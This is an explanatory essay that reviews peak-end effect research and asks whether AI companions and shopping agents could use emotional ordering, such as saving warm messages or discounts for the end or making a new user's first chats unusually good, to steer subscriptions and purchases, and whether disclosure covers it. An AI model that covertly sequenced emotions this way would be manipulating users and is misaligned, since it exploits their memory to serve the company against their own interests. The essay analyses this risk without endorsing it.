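# Peak-end sequencing by AI companions and agents: how emotional ordering can steer users, and whether disclosure can cover it

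## The peak-end effect and what it has to do with AI conversations

The peak-end effect is the tendency to judge a past experience mainly by its most intense moment, or peak, and its end. Psychologists documented it in the early 1990s in studies involving cold water, unpleasant films and medical procedures. It matters for AI conversations because many people now have long, personal conversations with chatbots, and a chatbot can influence how a conversation ends.

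Suppose a woman talks to a companion chatbot on Tuesday and Thursday evenings and gets the same four messages each time: a warm one about how well she handled a hard phone call with her sister, a joke, a question about dinner, and a reminder about the dentist. On Tuesday they come in that order, and on Thursday the order is reversed. She rates her mood from 0 to 10 after each message, giving 8, 5, 4, 3 on Tuesday and 3, 4, 5, 8 on Thursday. Both sets of ratings add up to 20, but if she is asked at the weekend which evening was nicer, the peak-end effect predicts that she will pick Thursday. Every message was true, and anyone checking them one at a time would find no difference between the two evenings.

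Experienced value is how good or bad an experience is moment by moment, while remembered value is how good or bad the person later judges it to have been. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) make much the same distinction in *Back to Bentham?*, using the economists' term "utility". They illustrate the role of memory with a story about a man with profound amnesia who owns two toasters. One gives him a painful shock, but he never remembers it, so every morning he is indifferent between the two. The shock is bad for him each time but doesn't affect what he chooses, because only remembered value carries over to the next morning.

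The same paper also derives a correct way to total an experience from mild axioms: adding a neutral stretch doesn't change the total, improving a moment never makes the whole worse, and swapping one stretch for a better one improves the whole. It follows that the total is a sum over time (the area under a curve of moment-by-moment feeling, possibly after rescaling). The order of the moments doesn't affect this sum, so by this standard Tuesday and Thursday are equal.

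The paper acknowledges a catch, which is that the ratings have to include any effect of order on the feelings themselves. A kind word may feel better after a quarrel than at breakfast, and in that case the reordering has improved the evening as well as the memory of it. Good storytellers and therapists do this all the time. Reordering is worrying when it improves only the memory.

### The cold-water experiment

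The best-known demonstration comes from Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*. They told 32 male students at the University of California, aged 19 to 39, to expect three sessions with a hand in cold water. In the short trial, each man held one hand in 14 °C water for 60 seconds. In the long trial, he held the other hand in 14 °C water for 60 seconds. He then kept it there for another 30 seconds while the experimenter, without telling him, let the water warm to about 15 °C, which is still painful for most people but less so. Half the men did the short trial first. Throughout both trials, each man turned a dial to rate his discomfort from 0 to 14.

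Before the supposed third session, the experimenter asked each man which of the two trials he wanted to repeat. Twenty-two of the 32 (69%) chose the long one, even though the short one would have caused them less pain.

The dial readings make the result more convincing than the headline number does. At the 60-second mark, average discomfort was almost identical in the two trials, 8.44 in the short and 8.34 in the long, so the men were comparing the same minute with and without an extra half-minute. As the water warmed in that half-minute, discomfort fell by two points or more for 21 of the men, from an average of 8.5 to 4.4, and 17 of them chose the long trial. The other 11 felt little or no relief and split 6 to 5 in favour of the short trial. The peak-end effect predicts this near-even split, because the two trials should leave about equally bad memories if the long one ends no better.

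Turning a dial to give live ratings might itself have drawn attention to the worst and last moments, so Kahneman and colleagues repeated the experiment with 37 new participants and no live ratings. Of these, 24 (65%) chose the long trial. That result alone is weak evidence, because random choices would produce at least that many about one time in twenty. Across both runs, 46 of 69 participants chose the long trial, which is hard to attribute to chance, though a third still chose the shorter one.

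After choosing, the men compared the two trials. On average they rated the long one as less uncomfortable overall, which is wrong, since it contained all the pain of the short one and more. They judged time better, and 17 of the 32 correctly said that the long trial had lasted longer, but they made little use of this. Their choices correlated .80 with remembered discomfort and only .16 with judged length. After comparing the durations, one man muttered, "The choice I made doesn't seem to make much sense." Psychologists use the term duration neglect for the small weight people give to the length of an experience when they judge it afterwards.

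The researchers agreed with him and called the choice a mistake, because adding pain to the end of an episode can only make the episode worse, a principle they call temporal monotonicity. Somebody might have a reason to accept the extra pain, but none of the men mentioned any advantage of the long trial. The researchers also didn't believe that a man offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have turned it down to sit in slowly warming water. They thought the men trusted their memories and chose the trial they remembered disliking less, rather than knowingly accepting more pain to have a nicer memory.

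Practice doesn't obviously correct this. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin describe a later version that used unpleasant noises instead of cold water. People made ten choices in a row, five of them between a long sound and a short one, and the pattern did not change over time.

### Snapshots and a simple formula

In *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) propose an explanation using an image from the novelist Milan Kundera, who wrote that memory makes photographs, not films. Replaying a film of an experience would show how long it lasted, but a few photographs show only how each moment felt. On this snapshot model, people average a handful of salient moments and ignore the rest. Adding a mildly bad moment to some very bad ones can improve that average, even though it would make a sum worse.

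To test this, they showed 32 students short clips with no plot, some pleasant (penguins diving off a glacier) and some horrible (an amputation). Each clip came in two versions, one about three times as long as the other, and each student saw only one. The students turned a knob to show how they felt from second to second, then gave an overall rating when the clip ended. For the pleasant clips, length made no reliable difference to the overall rating. The long version of one clip, waves breaking on a beach, even scored lower than the short one, 45 against 51 out of 100, although the live ratings stayed positive throughout. One clip with 16 viewers per version doesn't prove much. There is better evidence in the broader pattern, where the correlation between a clip's length and its overall rating was close to zero for both pleasant and horrible clips once the researchers allowed for the peak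 and the end.

The usual shorthand for all this is a formula:

remembered value = (peak + end) / 2

In an earlier experiment, published by Varey and Kahneman in 1992, people read series of discomfort ratings, supposedly made every five minutes by somebody going through something unpleasant, and judged how bad each episode had been overall. One series was 2-5-8. Its peak and end are both 8, so the formula gives a discomfort score of (8 + 8) / 2 = 8. Another was 2-5-8-4, which has the same peak but ends at 4, so its score is lower, at (8 + 4) / 2 = 6. Readers did judge the second episode much less unpleasant, although it added five more minutes of discomfort to the first and raised the sum of the ratings from 15 to 19. Across all the series, peak and end together accounted for 94% of the variation in people's judgements, and length added 3%.

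For the two evenings with the chatbot, where higher is better, the formula gives (8 + 3) / 2 = 5.5 for Tuesday and (8 + 8) / 2 = 8 for Thursday.

The equal weights are only a rough guide. They closely fitted the judgements of people reading numbers off a page, but fitted lived experience less well. In the film study, peak and end together correlated .78 with overall ratings of the pleasant clips, but for the unpleasant clips the peak alone (.76) did better than the two combined (.69). Fredrickson and Kahneman also describe an experiment with simulated queues, in which people who at first hoped for a short wait and then lost that hope judged the whole wait by the final disappointment, with no effect from the pleasant part. The weights therefore vary between studies, and sometimes one of the two moments almost entirely determines the overall judgement. These episodes were also short and people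 were mostly passive, which makes them quite different from a conversation.

One early study of conversation complicates the story of the two evenings. In doctoral research that Fredrickson and Kahneman summarise, Fredrickson had people talk with a new acquaintance in three half-hour sessions. Some believed the contact would end that day, while others expected to continue another day. People's feelings during the last conversation closely matched their judgement of the whole relationship if they thought it was over, but not at all if they expected more.

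A companion chatbot is always available, so it is not obvious what its user would regard as an ending. A goodbye ends that night's conversation, but it may have little effect on how she sees the relationship if she expects to return the next day. It may have a much larger effect if she is thinking of cancelling her subscription.

*Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (2022) offers weak early evidence of a similar effect with chatbots. Crowdworkers scored a chatbot's replies one by one and then the whole conversation, and their scores for later replies tended to track the final score more closely. The paper suggests this may be recency bias, with workers remembering the latest replies best. However, the workers were grading the chatbot's quality, not how comforted they felt, and the analysis did not cover peaks.

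### Companions, agents and nudges

An AI companion is a chatbot that a company offers for an ongoing personal or emotional relationship. New York law defines the term more narrowly. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025), the system must simulate a sustained human-like relationship in three ways, by retaining information from earlier sessions, asking emotional questions that go beyond answering the user, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. The definition excludes customer-service bots and products designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help. The unprompted questions matter most for emotional ordering, because a system that can raise a feeling at any time can place a strong moment almost anywhere in a conversation.

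The everyday use of "companion" is looser. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of five companion apps, counts personal advice, emotional support and role-play as companionship. It cites a survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17, of whom 72% had used an AI companion at least once and 52% used one regularly.

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks for a user, such as shopping or scheduling, and reports back. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) gives the examples of fetching information from a website and clicking a button on the user's behalf. Many chatbots don't qualify as agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of such products, included only systems that could, among other things, make at least three calls to outside tools without step-by-step instructions. Conversations with agents are drier than conversations with companions, but they still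 present information in some order. A shopping agent that has to report a late delivery date, a substituted item and a surprisingly large discount can mention the discount last, just above the button that approves the purchase.

Emotional sequencing is the deliberate or systematic timing of the emotionally strong moments in an interaction. The definition includes systematic timing because training could produce such a pattern without anyone having planned it.

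A nudge is a change in how a choice is presented that shifts behaviour without removing options or greatly changing incentives. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the term in 2008, and the standard case is putting fruit at eye level in a shop. Emotional sequencing can be called a nudge because the woman in the example keeps all her options and the price doesn't change. The fit is a little awkward, though, because she isn't choosing anything when the warm message arrives. She decides later whether to open the app again or pay for another month, and by then the ordering has already affected her memory.

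A covert nudge is one whose presence or purpose is undisclosed and that the person affected is unlikely to notice. Pajmon and Strle, in *The Transparency of Nudging*, use the term for influence that people are unaware of, and consider it the main threat to their autonomy. Michaelsen (2024), in *Transparency and nudging*, proposes that to deliberate freely, people need to know at least that a nudge is present and what it is meant to make them do. Ordering easily leaves users unaware of both, because they read every message but never see another order the messages could have come in.

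Disclosure can happen at two levels. A general notice, given once or in a policy, discloses that a system uses some kind of influence. A notice in the moment discloses that a particular message or ordering is meant to influence the user. Researchers, following Bovens, call these type and token transparency.

Kahneman and colleagues raised the disclosure problem at the end of the cold-water paper, where they imagined a physician who adds a stretch of milder pain to a procedure only so that the patient will remember it as less unpleasant. Researchers later did much the same in a trial with colonoscopy patients. Few patients would agree to the added pain if told about it beforehand, but most who went through both versions would ask for the longer one again. Kahneman and colleagues left open which preference should count. With a chatbot, the added ending is usually pleasant, so the user has even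 less reason to object at the time, and any harm comes from what she later does because of it. Can an AI system use the peak-end effect to steer people, and if so, is it enough to tell them?

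## How strong the effect is and where it fails

Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, pooled 174 effect sizes from research on the peak-end effect. Peak and end together correlated .58 with how people later judged the whole experience (95% confidence interval .49 to .66). They therefore account for about a third of the variation in those judgements (.58 squared is .34), which is a lot by the standards of psychology. An earlier version of the analysis, Alaybek's *A Meta-analysis of the Peak-End Rule and its Boundary Conditions* (2020), found a correlation of .57, drawing on 85 studies that reported a peak effect and 95 that reported an end effect.

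Peak and end predicted judgements better than most rival predictors, including the first moment, the least intense moment (the trough), the general trend and the amount of variation. The length of the experience predicted almost nothing, which also supports duration neglect.

The exception was the plain average of all the moments, which did about as well as peak and end. This matters a great deal for emotional sequencing because reordering messages doesn't change their average. The two evenings with the chatbot, rated 8, 5, 4, 3 and 3, 4, 5, 8, both average 5. If the woman's memory follows the peak and the end, the company can improve it by reordering the messages, but if it follows the average, the company has to give her a better conversation.

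### Telling peak-end from the average

The peak, the end and the average of an experience are hard to separate because they usually rise and fall together. Hsu, Propp and colleagues (2018), in *Mental effort and discomfort*, had 401 people add numbers on a screen and rate their discomfort about once a minute. A few minutes after the task, they asked how uncomfortable it had been in total. The answers correlated .84 with the worst rating, .76 with the last and .86 with the average. Somebody who hates mental arithmetic will score high on all three, so any of them will predict how much discomfort she remembers.

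Medical consultations are conversations, but the effect of their endings is also hard to separate from that of the rest of the visit. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care*, surveyed 324 patients, most of them within minutes of seeing a doctor. Trust in the doctor correlated .86 with ratings of the end of the visit, .84 with ratings of the process and .83 with ratings of the high points. These differences are too small to support much of a conclusion, especially since each patient gave all the ratings in one sitting.

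Some of the classic demonstrations are ambiguous in the same way. Varey and Kahneman's readers judged the discomfort series 2-5-8-4 to be less unpleasant than 2-5-8, as the peak-end formula predicts. But the average also falls, from 5 to 4.75, so it gets the direction right as well. (It does struggle to explain why the readers saw such a large difference.)

More basically, a correlation doesn't show that moving a peak changes a memory. A user in a good mood may rate her best moment, her last moment and the whole conversation highly, without any of these ratings influencing the others. Or a conversation may end warmly because it went well. To measure the effect of order, researchers have to change it and keep everything else the same.

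Ariely and Zauberman (2000), in *On the Making of an Experience*, tested the effect of order using annoying noises. They built 50-second sequences from the same set of five-second blocks, so every sequence had the same loudest moment and total amount of noise. Fifty-four students rated how annoying each sequence had been, from 0 to 100. Sequences that got louder towards the end averaged 81, and those that got quieter averaged 51. One group also rated the noise as it played, and those ratings closely followed the loudness. This suggests that the order mostly changed the judgement afterwards.

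This large effect came from order alone, and it is the most direct evidence that sequencing could work. But the loudest moment was the same throughout, so the result is about endings and trends. It doesn't show that moving a peak around in the middle would have any effect.

The effect weakened when the researchers split the sequences into five parts with short silences. The averages moved to 74 and 59, so the gap fell from 30 points to about 15. Asking for live ratings also weakened the influence of order, and Ariely and Zauberman suspect that it led the students to divide up the experience themselves.

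They illustrate the idea with a simple rule, in which people judge each unbroken stretch by the midpoint between its average and its end, and then average the stretches. Applied to the two evenings, it works like this:

- As one unbroken conversation, Tuesday scores (5 + 3) / 2 = 4 and Thursday (5 + 8) / 2 = 6.5, a gap of 2.5.
- With a pause halfway, Tuesday's two parts score 5.75 and 3.25, which average 4.5. Thursday's score 3.75 and 7.25, which average 5.5. The gap is now 1.
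- If every message counts as a separate experience, both evenings score 5 and the gap disappears.

Nobody has fitted this rule to chatbot data, but it suggests how order could matter within an episode while the average matters across episodes. Ariely and Zauberman describe an earlier pain experiment that gives tentative support for this. People's judgement of each pain sequence depended on its pattern, but their ratings of the whole hour, given after 42 sequences, followed the average. They caution that the experiment had little power to test the point.

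### Are endings special?

Tully and Meyvis argued in 2016 that endings are not inherently overweighted. They reproduced findings that look like an end effect but concluded that other processes caused them. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether a moment gains weight simply by being last, rather than whether last moments tend to matter.

One alternative explanation is ease of recall. In *Retrospective evaluations of sequences*, Poirier, Kusev and colleagues (2015) asked people to rate the pleasantness of word lists that contained a negative item, and found that the item's position biased the ratings. They attribute such biases to whichever moments are easiest to remember at the time of judging. On this view, the end matters because it is fresh, and a vivid moment in the middle could matter just as much. Another explanation is the meaning people give to the ending. Bhargave (2008) notes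 in *Aspects of Experiences* that an ending may draw more attention when people know in advance that it is final, or when it is the outcome of something they were trying to achieve.

On the other side, *'Happy ending effect' can bias future decisions, say scientists* (Medical Xpress, 2020) covers research at the University of Cambridge. Vestergaard, one of the scientists, says people are drawn to the quality of the final moment, and that politicians exploit this by trying to look successful near the end of their term. The example can't settle the dispute, because the last months before an election are also the easiest to remember.

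For small pleasures, the effect may be absent. An earlier study found that children were less satisfied with a chocolate bar followed by bubblegum than with the chocolate bar alone. Mah and Bernstein (2019), in *No Peak-End Rule for Simple Positive Experiences Observed in Children and Adults*, looked for the same pattern in three experiments with 988 people aged 2 to 97. In the first, people who received only a Mars bar rated their satisfaction at 5.72 out of 7, compared with 5.76 for those who then received a lollipop and 5.59 for those who received the lollipop first. These differences are within chance, and a Bayesian analysis favoured no effect by 12 to 1. Receiving two sweets takes a few seconds, and people gave their ratings before eating them, so the experiment differs greatly from an evening's conversation. Still, the result counts against the idea that any small treat at the end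 will improve a memory.

### Varied experiences and ordinary days

Many of the early experiments used one kind of feeling at a time, such as pain or annoyance. To study something closer to life, Strijbosch, Mitas and colleagues (2019), in *From Experience to Memory*, showed 40 students a 14-minute virtual-reality film in which two scientists wake an android, played by the viewer. The scientists are delighted, until one of them kills the other and unplugs the android. Afterwards the students retold the film, rated it overall and then rated how they had felt during each part of their retelling.

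Straight after the film, the best moment explained 42% of the variation in overall ratings and the average explained 29%. The end was not a significant predictor. About a week later, the average explained 46%, and peak and end combined explained 29%. With only 40 viewers, a gap of that size could be due to chance. Viewers also gave the part-by-part ratings from memory, so the study compares one kind of memory with another.

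The peak-end formula is also ambiguous for the film, because the students' best and worst moments were about equally intense. On a scale where 5 is neutral, the best moments averaged 7.3, the worst 2.4, and the end 3.8. Averaging the end with the best moment gives a score of about 5.5, while averaging it with the worst gives 3.1. A conversation that contains both a quarrel and a reconciliation would have the same problem.

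Whole days are more varied still. In *Evaluating multiepisode events*, Miron-Shatz (2009) asked 810 people in the United States, 820 in France and 805 in Denmark to go through the previous day episode by episode and report how they had felt in each. Their average feeling, weighted by the length of each episode, best predicted how they judged the day. They ignored the end of the day. Awful moments affected their judgements, and wonderful ones occasionally did, more so when people compared the day with others than when they judged it by itself.

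Miron-Shatz's findings don't prove that ordering is harmless in ordinary life. Participants reported their feelings a day later, so their rating of each episode was itself a memory, and how the episode ended may already have affected it. Miron-Shatz also points out that a day is not a cohesive unit and that the findings may not extend to cohesive experiences.

A more recent study, *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!* (Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues, 2025), does find the effect in everyday life. It draws on 131,575 reports from 1,889 people, about 70 each. When these people later judged their well-being over the whole period, peaks and ends had a disproportionate influence. The size of that influence depended on whether the question was global or more specific, and on whether "peak" and "end" meant a moment, a day or a week. So part of the disagreement between studies may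 come from how researchers phrase the question. It is unclear which wording comes closest to the judgement a user makes when deciding whether to keep a subscription.

### Delay and familiarity

Most researchers ask for a judgement soon after the experience, while many real decisions come later. In a study of holidays that Strijbosch and colleagues summarise, peaks and ends predicted overall ratings the day after the holiday and three weeks after it, but not at seven weeks. The usual estimate that the change happens between three and seven weeks comes from this study, and it is rough because the researchers took no measurements in between. Li and colleagues explain that people judging an experience after a long interval rely less on the details of the episode and more on general knowledge of what that kind of experience is like.

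The timing probably varies with the experience. Patients who rated painful medical procedures again a month later gave ratings close to their original ones. For the virtual-reality film, peaks seemed to matter less within about a week. In another holiday study that Li and colleagues cite, the average over 24-hour periods was the best predictor both immediately and a month later, so peaks and ends did not dominate even at first.

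In three studies of enjoyable experiences, Bhargave found that delayed judgements reflected the new parts of an experience more than the familiar ones. A familiar peak or end could influence an immediate judgement and then have no effect on later ones. He attributes this to interference. People can easily tell a recent experience apart from earlier ones, but over time they confuse it with similar experiences.

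Duration neglect may also weaken with familiarity. A student thesis by Schuttevaar cites a 2009 study by Morewedge and colleagues in which the neglect disappeared once people knew the situation well enough. A regular user may therefore notice that her chats have been getting longer and hold it against the app.

### A word-learning app

*The Peak–End Rule and Retrospective Emotional Valence in Digital Learning Tasks* (Xie and Li, 2026) is the nearest digital test of peaks and ends. In its first experiment, 32 students used MaiMemo, a Chinese vocabulary app, to learn either four words in about one minute or eight in about two. They then watched a replay of their screen, rated each page and rated the whole task. The two groups' overall ratings were similar, at 7.0 and 6.7 out of 9. Across both groups, overall ratings correlated much more strongly with the midpoint of peak and end (.76) than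 with the average page rating (.31).

The second experiment changed the app itself. Xie and Li added brighter colours and a cartoon character to the page that congratulates users on finishing, to the final check-in page, to both or to neither. Fifty-six students, 14 in each group, rated the task from −4 to 4:

| Brightened page | Overall rating |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1.60 |
| Completion page (the likely peak) | 2.60 |
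| Check-in page (the end) | 2.69 |
| Both | 2.87 |

The paper's figures imply that the task had about 19 pages. Brightening the completion page raised that page's rating by about 1.3 points. If people rated the task by averaging its pages, the overall rating should have risen by less than 0.1, but it rose by a full point. Brightening a second page near the end added little.

Xie and Li made pages more pleasant without reordering them, so their experiment can't show that reordering unchanged pages would work. They also chose the peak page on weak evidence, from six of the 16 students who had learned eight words. They collected overall ratings right after the replay, when the last page was fresh. The lack of any follow-up is a serious gap for applying the result to subscriptions, because the peak and end effects may fade within days or weeks.

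### Companion chats

Unlike holding a hand in cold water, many companion chats are mild and wander between topics, and users can stop halfway and return an hour later. Each of these features should weaken the effect of order. Frequent use should weaken it too, because the hundredth warm goodnight resembles the earlier ones and will probably blur into them.

The end of a chat is also hard to identify, since the woman may fall asleep partway through or return to the same thread at breakfast. Even a clear goodnight is rarely final, and the early research on new acquaintances suggests that an ending matters less when people expect to talk again.

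Frequent use does not remove the risk, though. Suppose she remembers each evening as one unbroken conversation, following Ariely and Zauberman's rule, and then judges the month by averaging the evenings. Thirty evenings in Tuesday's order average 4, and thirty in Thursday's order average 6.5. Averaging protects her against a system that arranges one spectacular evening at the end of the month, but not against one that arranges every evening.

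Delay protects daily users less than it seems to. By the time a monthly subscription renews, the peaks and endings of the first chats may have faded from memory, but a daily user still remembers how last night's chat ended.

Other features of companion chats favour the effect. Some conversations are intense because people talk to these systems about bereavements and break-ups, and Li and colleagues conclude that peaks and ends matter more relative to the average as emotional intensity rises. The moments are also personal. In a review of the peak-end evidence, Fredrickson hypothesised that moments rich in information about oneself will dominate how people judge an experience, and a chatbot that remembers a user's history is well placed to produce such moments.

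The effect should be strongest for a new user who has one long, emotional conversation and sees a subscription offer as soon as it ends. It should be much weaker for someone who had routine chats every night for a year and, after a month away, is deciding whether to return.

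## How a remembered conversation shapes the next choice

When the woman decides whether to pay for another month of her chatbot, she has to guess how next month's conversations will feel, mostly from how she remembers the earlier ones. According to the review *Predicted and Remembered Emotion*, people use the same memory system to predict feelings and to recall them, and show similar biases in both. So if a well-placed ending has made Thursday seem better than it was, it should also make next Thursday look more appealing. She may still cancel if money is short.

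In *What to Do on Spring Break*, Wirtz, Kruger and colleagues (2003) compared how experience and memory influence what people want to do again. Handheld computers prompted 41 students seven times a day during a holiday to report how they felt. The students also predicted their enjoyment two weeks before the holiday and recalled it four weeks afterwards. About a week after that, they said whether they would take the same holiday again.

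Students who had felt better on holiday were keener to repeat it. But when the researchers analysed expectations, experiences and memories together, only memories directly predicted how much students wanted to go again. This is a little surprising, because the reports made during the holiday were averaged over dozens of measurements and should have been more reliable. Timing may partly explain the result, since students reported their memories much closer to when they were asked about repeating the holiday. The study also measured only what students said they would like to do, not whether they booked another trip.

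Two findings about food relate more directly to behaviour. In the three experiments in *Interference of the End*, how soon people wanted a food again depended on how much they remembered enjoying the end of eating it, rather than the beginning. Carnegie Mellon University describes a test in Morewedge's research in which people could collect a free bag of truffles. Those who had eaten a larger portion took four days longer to collect it than those who had eaten one truffle. Morewedge argues that enjoyment of the last bite determines how long people wait, but those who ate more may also have had enough truffles for a while. If Morewedge is right, a company could bring users back sooner by ending a chat while it is still enjoyable than by letting it drag on.

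People can also choose badly right after seeing their options. In the Cambridge research on happy endings, 27 men lay in a brain scanner and chose which of two pots of coins was worth more. According to Cosmos' *It shouldn't be just about happy endings*, activity in the amygdala reflected the overall value of what they had seen, while activity in the anterior insula was associated with marking it down if it had got worse over time.

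A better ending doesn't always change expectations, however. Elmberg and Ekström (2020), in *Effect of the trajectory of exertional breathlessness on symptom recall and anticipation*, studied 92 patients taking an exercise test on a stationary bicycle. At peak effort, 45 stopped and the other 47 pedalled for two more minutes at about half the load. On a 10-point scale, breathlessness at the end averaged 6.5 for those who stopped and 5.6 for those who continued. Half an hour later, the two groups remembered almost the same breathlessness (5.7 and 5.5). They also expected similar breathlessness if they repeated the test in a few days (5.0 and 4.5), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

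Elmberg and Ekström designed the trial to detect a one-point difference in memory, so it could have missed a smaller one. Both groups also had about ten minutes of recovery after pedalling. If the patients thought of the recovery as the end, the two groups had much the same ending. A chatbot's designer would face the same difficulty, because users decide what counts as the end of a conversation.

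### The colonoscopy trial

*Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003) provides the best evidence that a changed ending can affect a real decision. A colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible tube, can be painful. The researchers recruited 682 outpatients in Ontario in 1994 and 1995. Staff opened a sealed envelope with each patient's random assignment only in the final stage of the procedure, so they couldn't treat the groups differently before then. For 337 patients, the doctor let the tip of the tube rest in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it, which made the final minutes less painful. The other 345 had the standard procedure. Nobody told the patients which version they were having.

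Patients rated their pain every minute from 0 to 10. Their worst pain was about the same in both groups (8.0 with the added ending and 8.1 without), but pain in the last three minutes averaged 1.7 with the added ending and 2.5 without. The added ending made patients remember the procedure as slightly less uncomfortable. Afterwards, they rated their total discomfort at 4.4 out of 10, compared with 4.9 for the others (p = 0.006), and fewer of them ranked the colonoscopy as the worst of eight unpleasant experiences (8% compared with 14%).

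Redelmeier and colleagues searched billing records over a median of 5.3 years to see which patients came back. Of the patients with the added ending, 53% had another colonoscopy, compared with 48% of the rest. The added ending raised the odds of returning by an estimated 18%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 13% lower to 59% higher, so chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

The researchers then adjusted for whether patients had had a colonoscopy before, why they were having this one and whether the doctor found anything abnormal. The estimated increase in the odds of returning rose to 41%, with an interval from 2% to 96% (p = 0.038). The adjustment is reasonable because patients with an earlier colonoscopy, a follow-up appointment or an abnormal finding were all more likely to return, and the group with the added ending happened to have fewer of each. The raw figures therefore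 probably understate the effect. However, the researchers chose these three factors because they predicted returning in the same data, and the adjusted interval only just excludes no effect. Armitage (2025), in *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule*, an ethical analysis of the practice, describes return rates as significantly higher after the longer procedure, but only the adjusted difference is statistically significant.

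The added ending seemed to have the most effect on patients who were less likely to return. Among those with at least two of the three factors that predicted returning, about 72% returned with or without the added ending. Among those with one or none, 43% returned after the added ending and 32% after the standard procedure (p = 0.023). A subgroup result is limited evidence, but the pattern makes sense. A patient whose doctor has found polyps has a strong reason to return whatever she remembers. Likewise, somebody who opens a chatbot every day for work will probably keep doing so, while a pleasant memory could more easily sway a new user who is unsure about it.

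The trial also fits the holiday study. The pain patients reported during the procedure did not significantly predict whether they returned, but their memory of it did. Of those who ranked the colonoscopy as the worst experience on the list, 45% came back, compared with 64% of those who ranked it least bad. This comparison isn't randomised, so something else, such as general anxiety about hospitals, could explain both the bad memory and the reluctance to return.

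### Two robots and 1,000 yen

*Designing nudge agents that promote human altruism* (Hang, Ono and Yamada, 2021) reports the experiment closest to emotional sequencing by an AI system. The researchers showed 150 people, recruited online in Japan, a video of two virtual robots arranging tables and chairs in a meeting room. One robot's battery runs out, an alarm sounds, and the other robot comes over and shares its power. The video also contains dull scenes of office work, such as typing. Some people saw the rescue at the beginning of the video and others saw it at the end. The researchers excluded 14 people who failed comprehension questions about the video, leaving 136.

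The researchers intended the rescue to be the peak, and in a separate check, most viewers of each version named it as the most memorable part of the video. The experiment therefore moved a peak from the start of an experience to its end, as a chatbot would if it saved its warmest message for last.

Everyone then saw a picture of the robot whose battery had died and said how much they would give it if they had an extra 1,000 yen. People who saw the rescue first offered 409 yen on average, and people who saw it last offered 512 (p = 0.039). The order accounted for about 3% of the variation in the amounts offered. Hang and colleagues also varied whether people saw a second scene in which a robot ignored its colleague, but this made no significant difference.

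The result is in the predicted direction, but the evidence is weak. It comes from one small study, and a p-value of 0.039 is only modest evidence against chance. Participants didn't actually give away any money, and a robot has no obvious use for 1,000 yen. They also watched a video rather than talking with the robots.

Simpler explanations than the peak-end effect could also account for the larger gifts. People who saw the rescue last had just watched an act of generosity when the researchers asked them to give, which may have primed them to be generous. They also had a fresher memory of the stranded robot. Hang and colleagues didn't ask how people remembered the video as a whole, so we can't tell whether a more favorable memory of it led them to give more. In a stronger test, researchers would also ask people to judge the video overall, wait a day, and then offer them a choice unrelated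 to helping.

Priming would still be useful to a company. If a shopping agent asks for approval right after good news, the user may agree because she is in a good mood, even if her memory of the whole exchange hasn't changed.

### Choosing by the best memory

The experiments involve one choice each, but a chatbot user decides again every evening, and each decision affects what she will remember at the next one. Harris (2015), in *Random walkers with extreme value memory*, built a mathematical model of this. A simulated person repeatedly chooses between two options and gets an experience of random quality each time. She remembers only the best experience she has had with each option, and the better that memory is, the more likely she is to choose the option again:

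P(A) = e^(A/T) / (e^(A/T) + e^(B/T))

Here P(A) is the probability of choosing the first option, A and B are the best remembered experiences with the two options, and e is about 2.718. Economists call this a logit rule. T is the noise, which is everything other than memory that affects the choice, such as a flat phone battery or a friend's suggestion. She almost always picks the option with the better memory when T is close to zero, and picks each option about half the time when T is very large.

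Suppose the woman spends her evenings either talking to the chatbot or phoning a friend. Her best evening with the chatbot was a 9 and her best with the friend was a 7, but evenings with the chatbot average 5 and evenings with the friend average 6. Let T be 2. Only the difference between the two options matters, so the calculation is short:

- If she goes by peaks, the difference is 9 − 7 = 2. Dividing by T gives 1, and the probability of choosing the chatbot is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or 73%.
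- If she goes by averages, the difference is 5 − 6 = −1. Dividing by T gives −0.5, and the probability is 1 / (1 + e^(0.5)), or 38%.

She would therefore usually choose the option that gives her the worse evening on average. With less noise, the peak influences her choice even more. She would choose the chatbot 98% of the time at T = 0.5, but only 55% of the time at T = 10.

Repetition can make this worse. Each evening with the chatbot could raise its highest score above 9, and a dull evening can't lower that score. The friend's highest score can rise above 7 only if the woman phones, which she now does less often. If she went by averages, a run of dull evenings would eventually put her off the chatbot.

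Mitsokapas and Harris (2021), in *Decision-making with distorted memory*, studied this trap when one option really is better than the other. In their main example, the average payoff is 1 for the better option and 0.5 for the worse one, and larger payoffs are rarer for both. With almost no noise, each simulated person sticks with whichever option she tried first, so half keep choosing the worse one and the average payoff is 0.75. With extreme noise, people choose at random, and the average is again 0.75.

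The best result comes from an intermediate noise level, about 0.5 in this example. At that level, people stuck with the worse option occasionally try the other by chance, and one try is often enough to make them switch. Their memories still influence them enough to keep them with the better option afterwards. Over many choices, the average payoff approaches 1. Moderate disruption therefore helps people in the model, and a week's holiday without her phone might help the woman if it leads her to ring her friend.

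The strength of the trap also depends on how rare and how extreme the best experiences are. Harris compared equally good options. If an experience occasionally turns out vastly better than usual, people eventually settle on one option however much noise there is. In the model, the product that is hardest to leave would be one that is usually mediocre and very occasionally wonderful. If quality has a ceiling, both options eventually produce an experience close to it, and people then choose them about equally often. On a scale from 0 to 10, the woman could escape once the friend has also given her a nearly perfect evening, if evenings with the friend can be that good. This might take a long time if she rarely phones the friend.

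Mitsokapas and Harris suggest that an outside organisation could help people by adding disruption or by changing their early experiences. A company could use the second method for its own benefit by making a new user's first few conversations unusually good. The person in their simulation never forgets a peak, so one excellent conversation in the first week would keep attracting her long after the chats had become ordinary.

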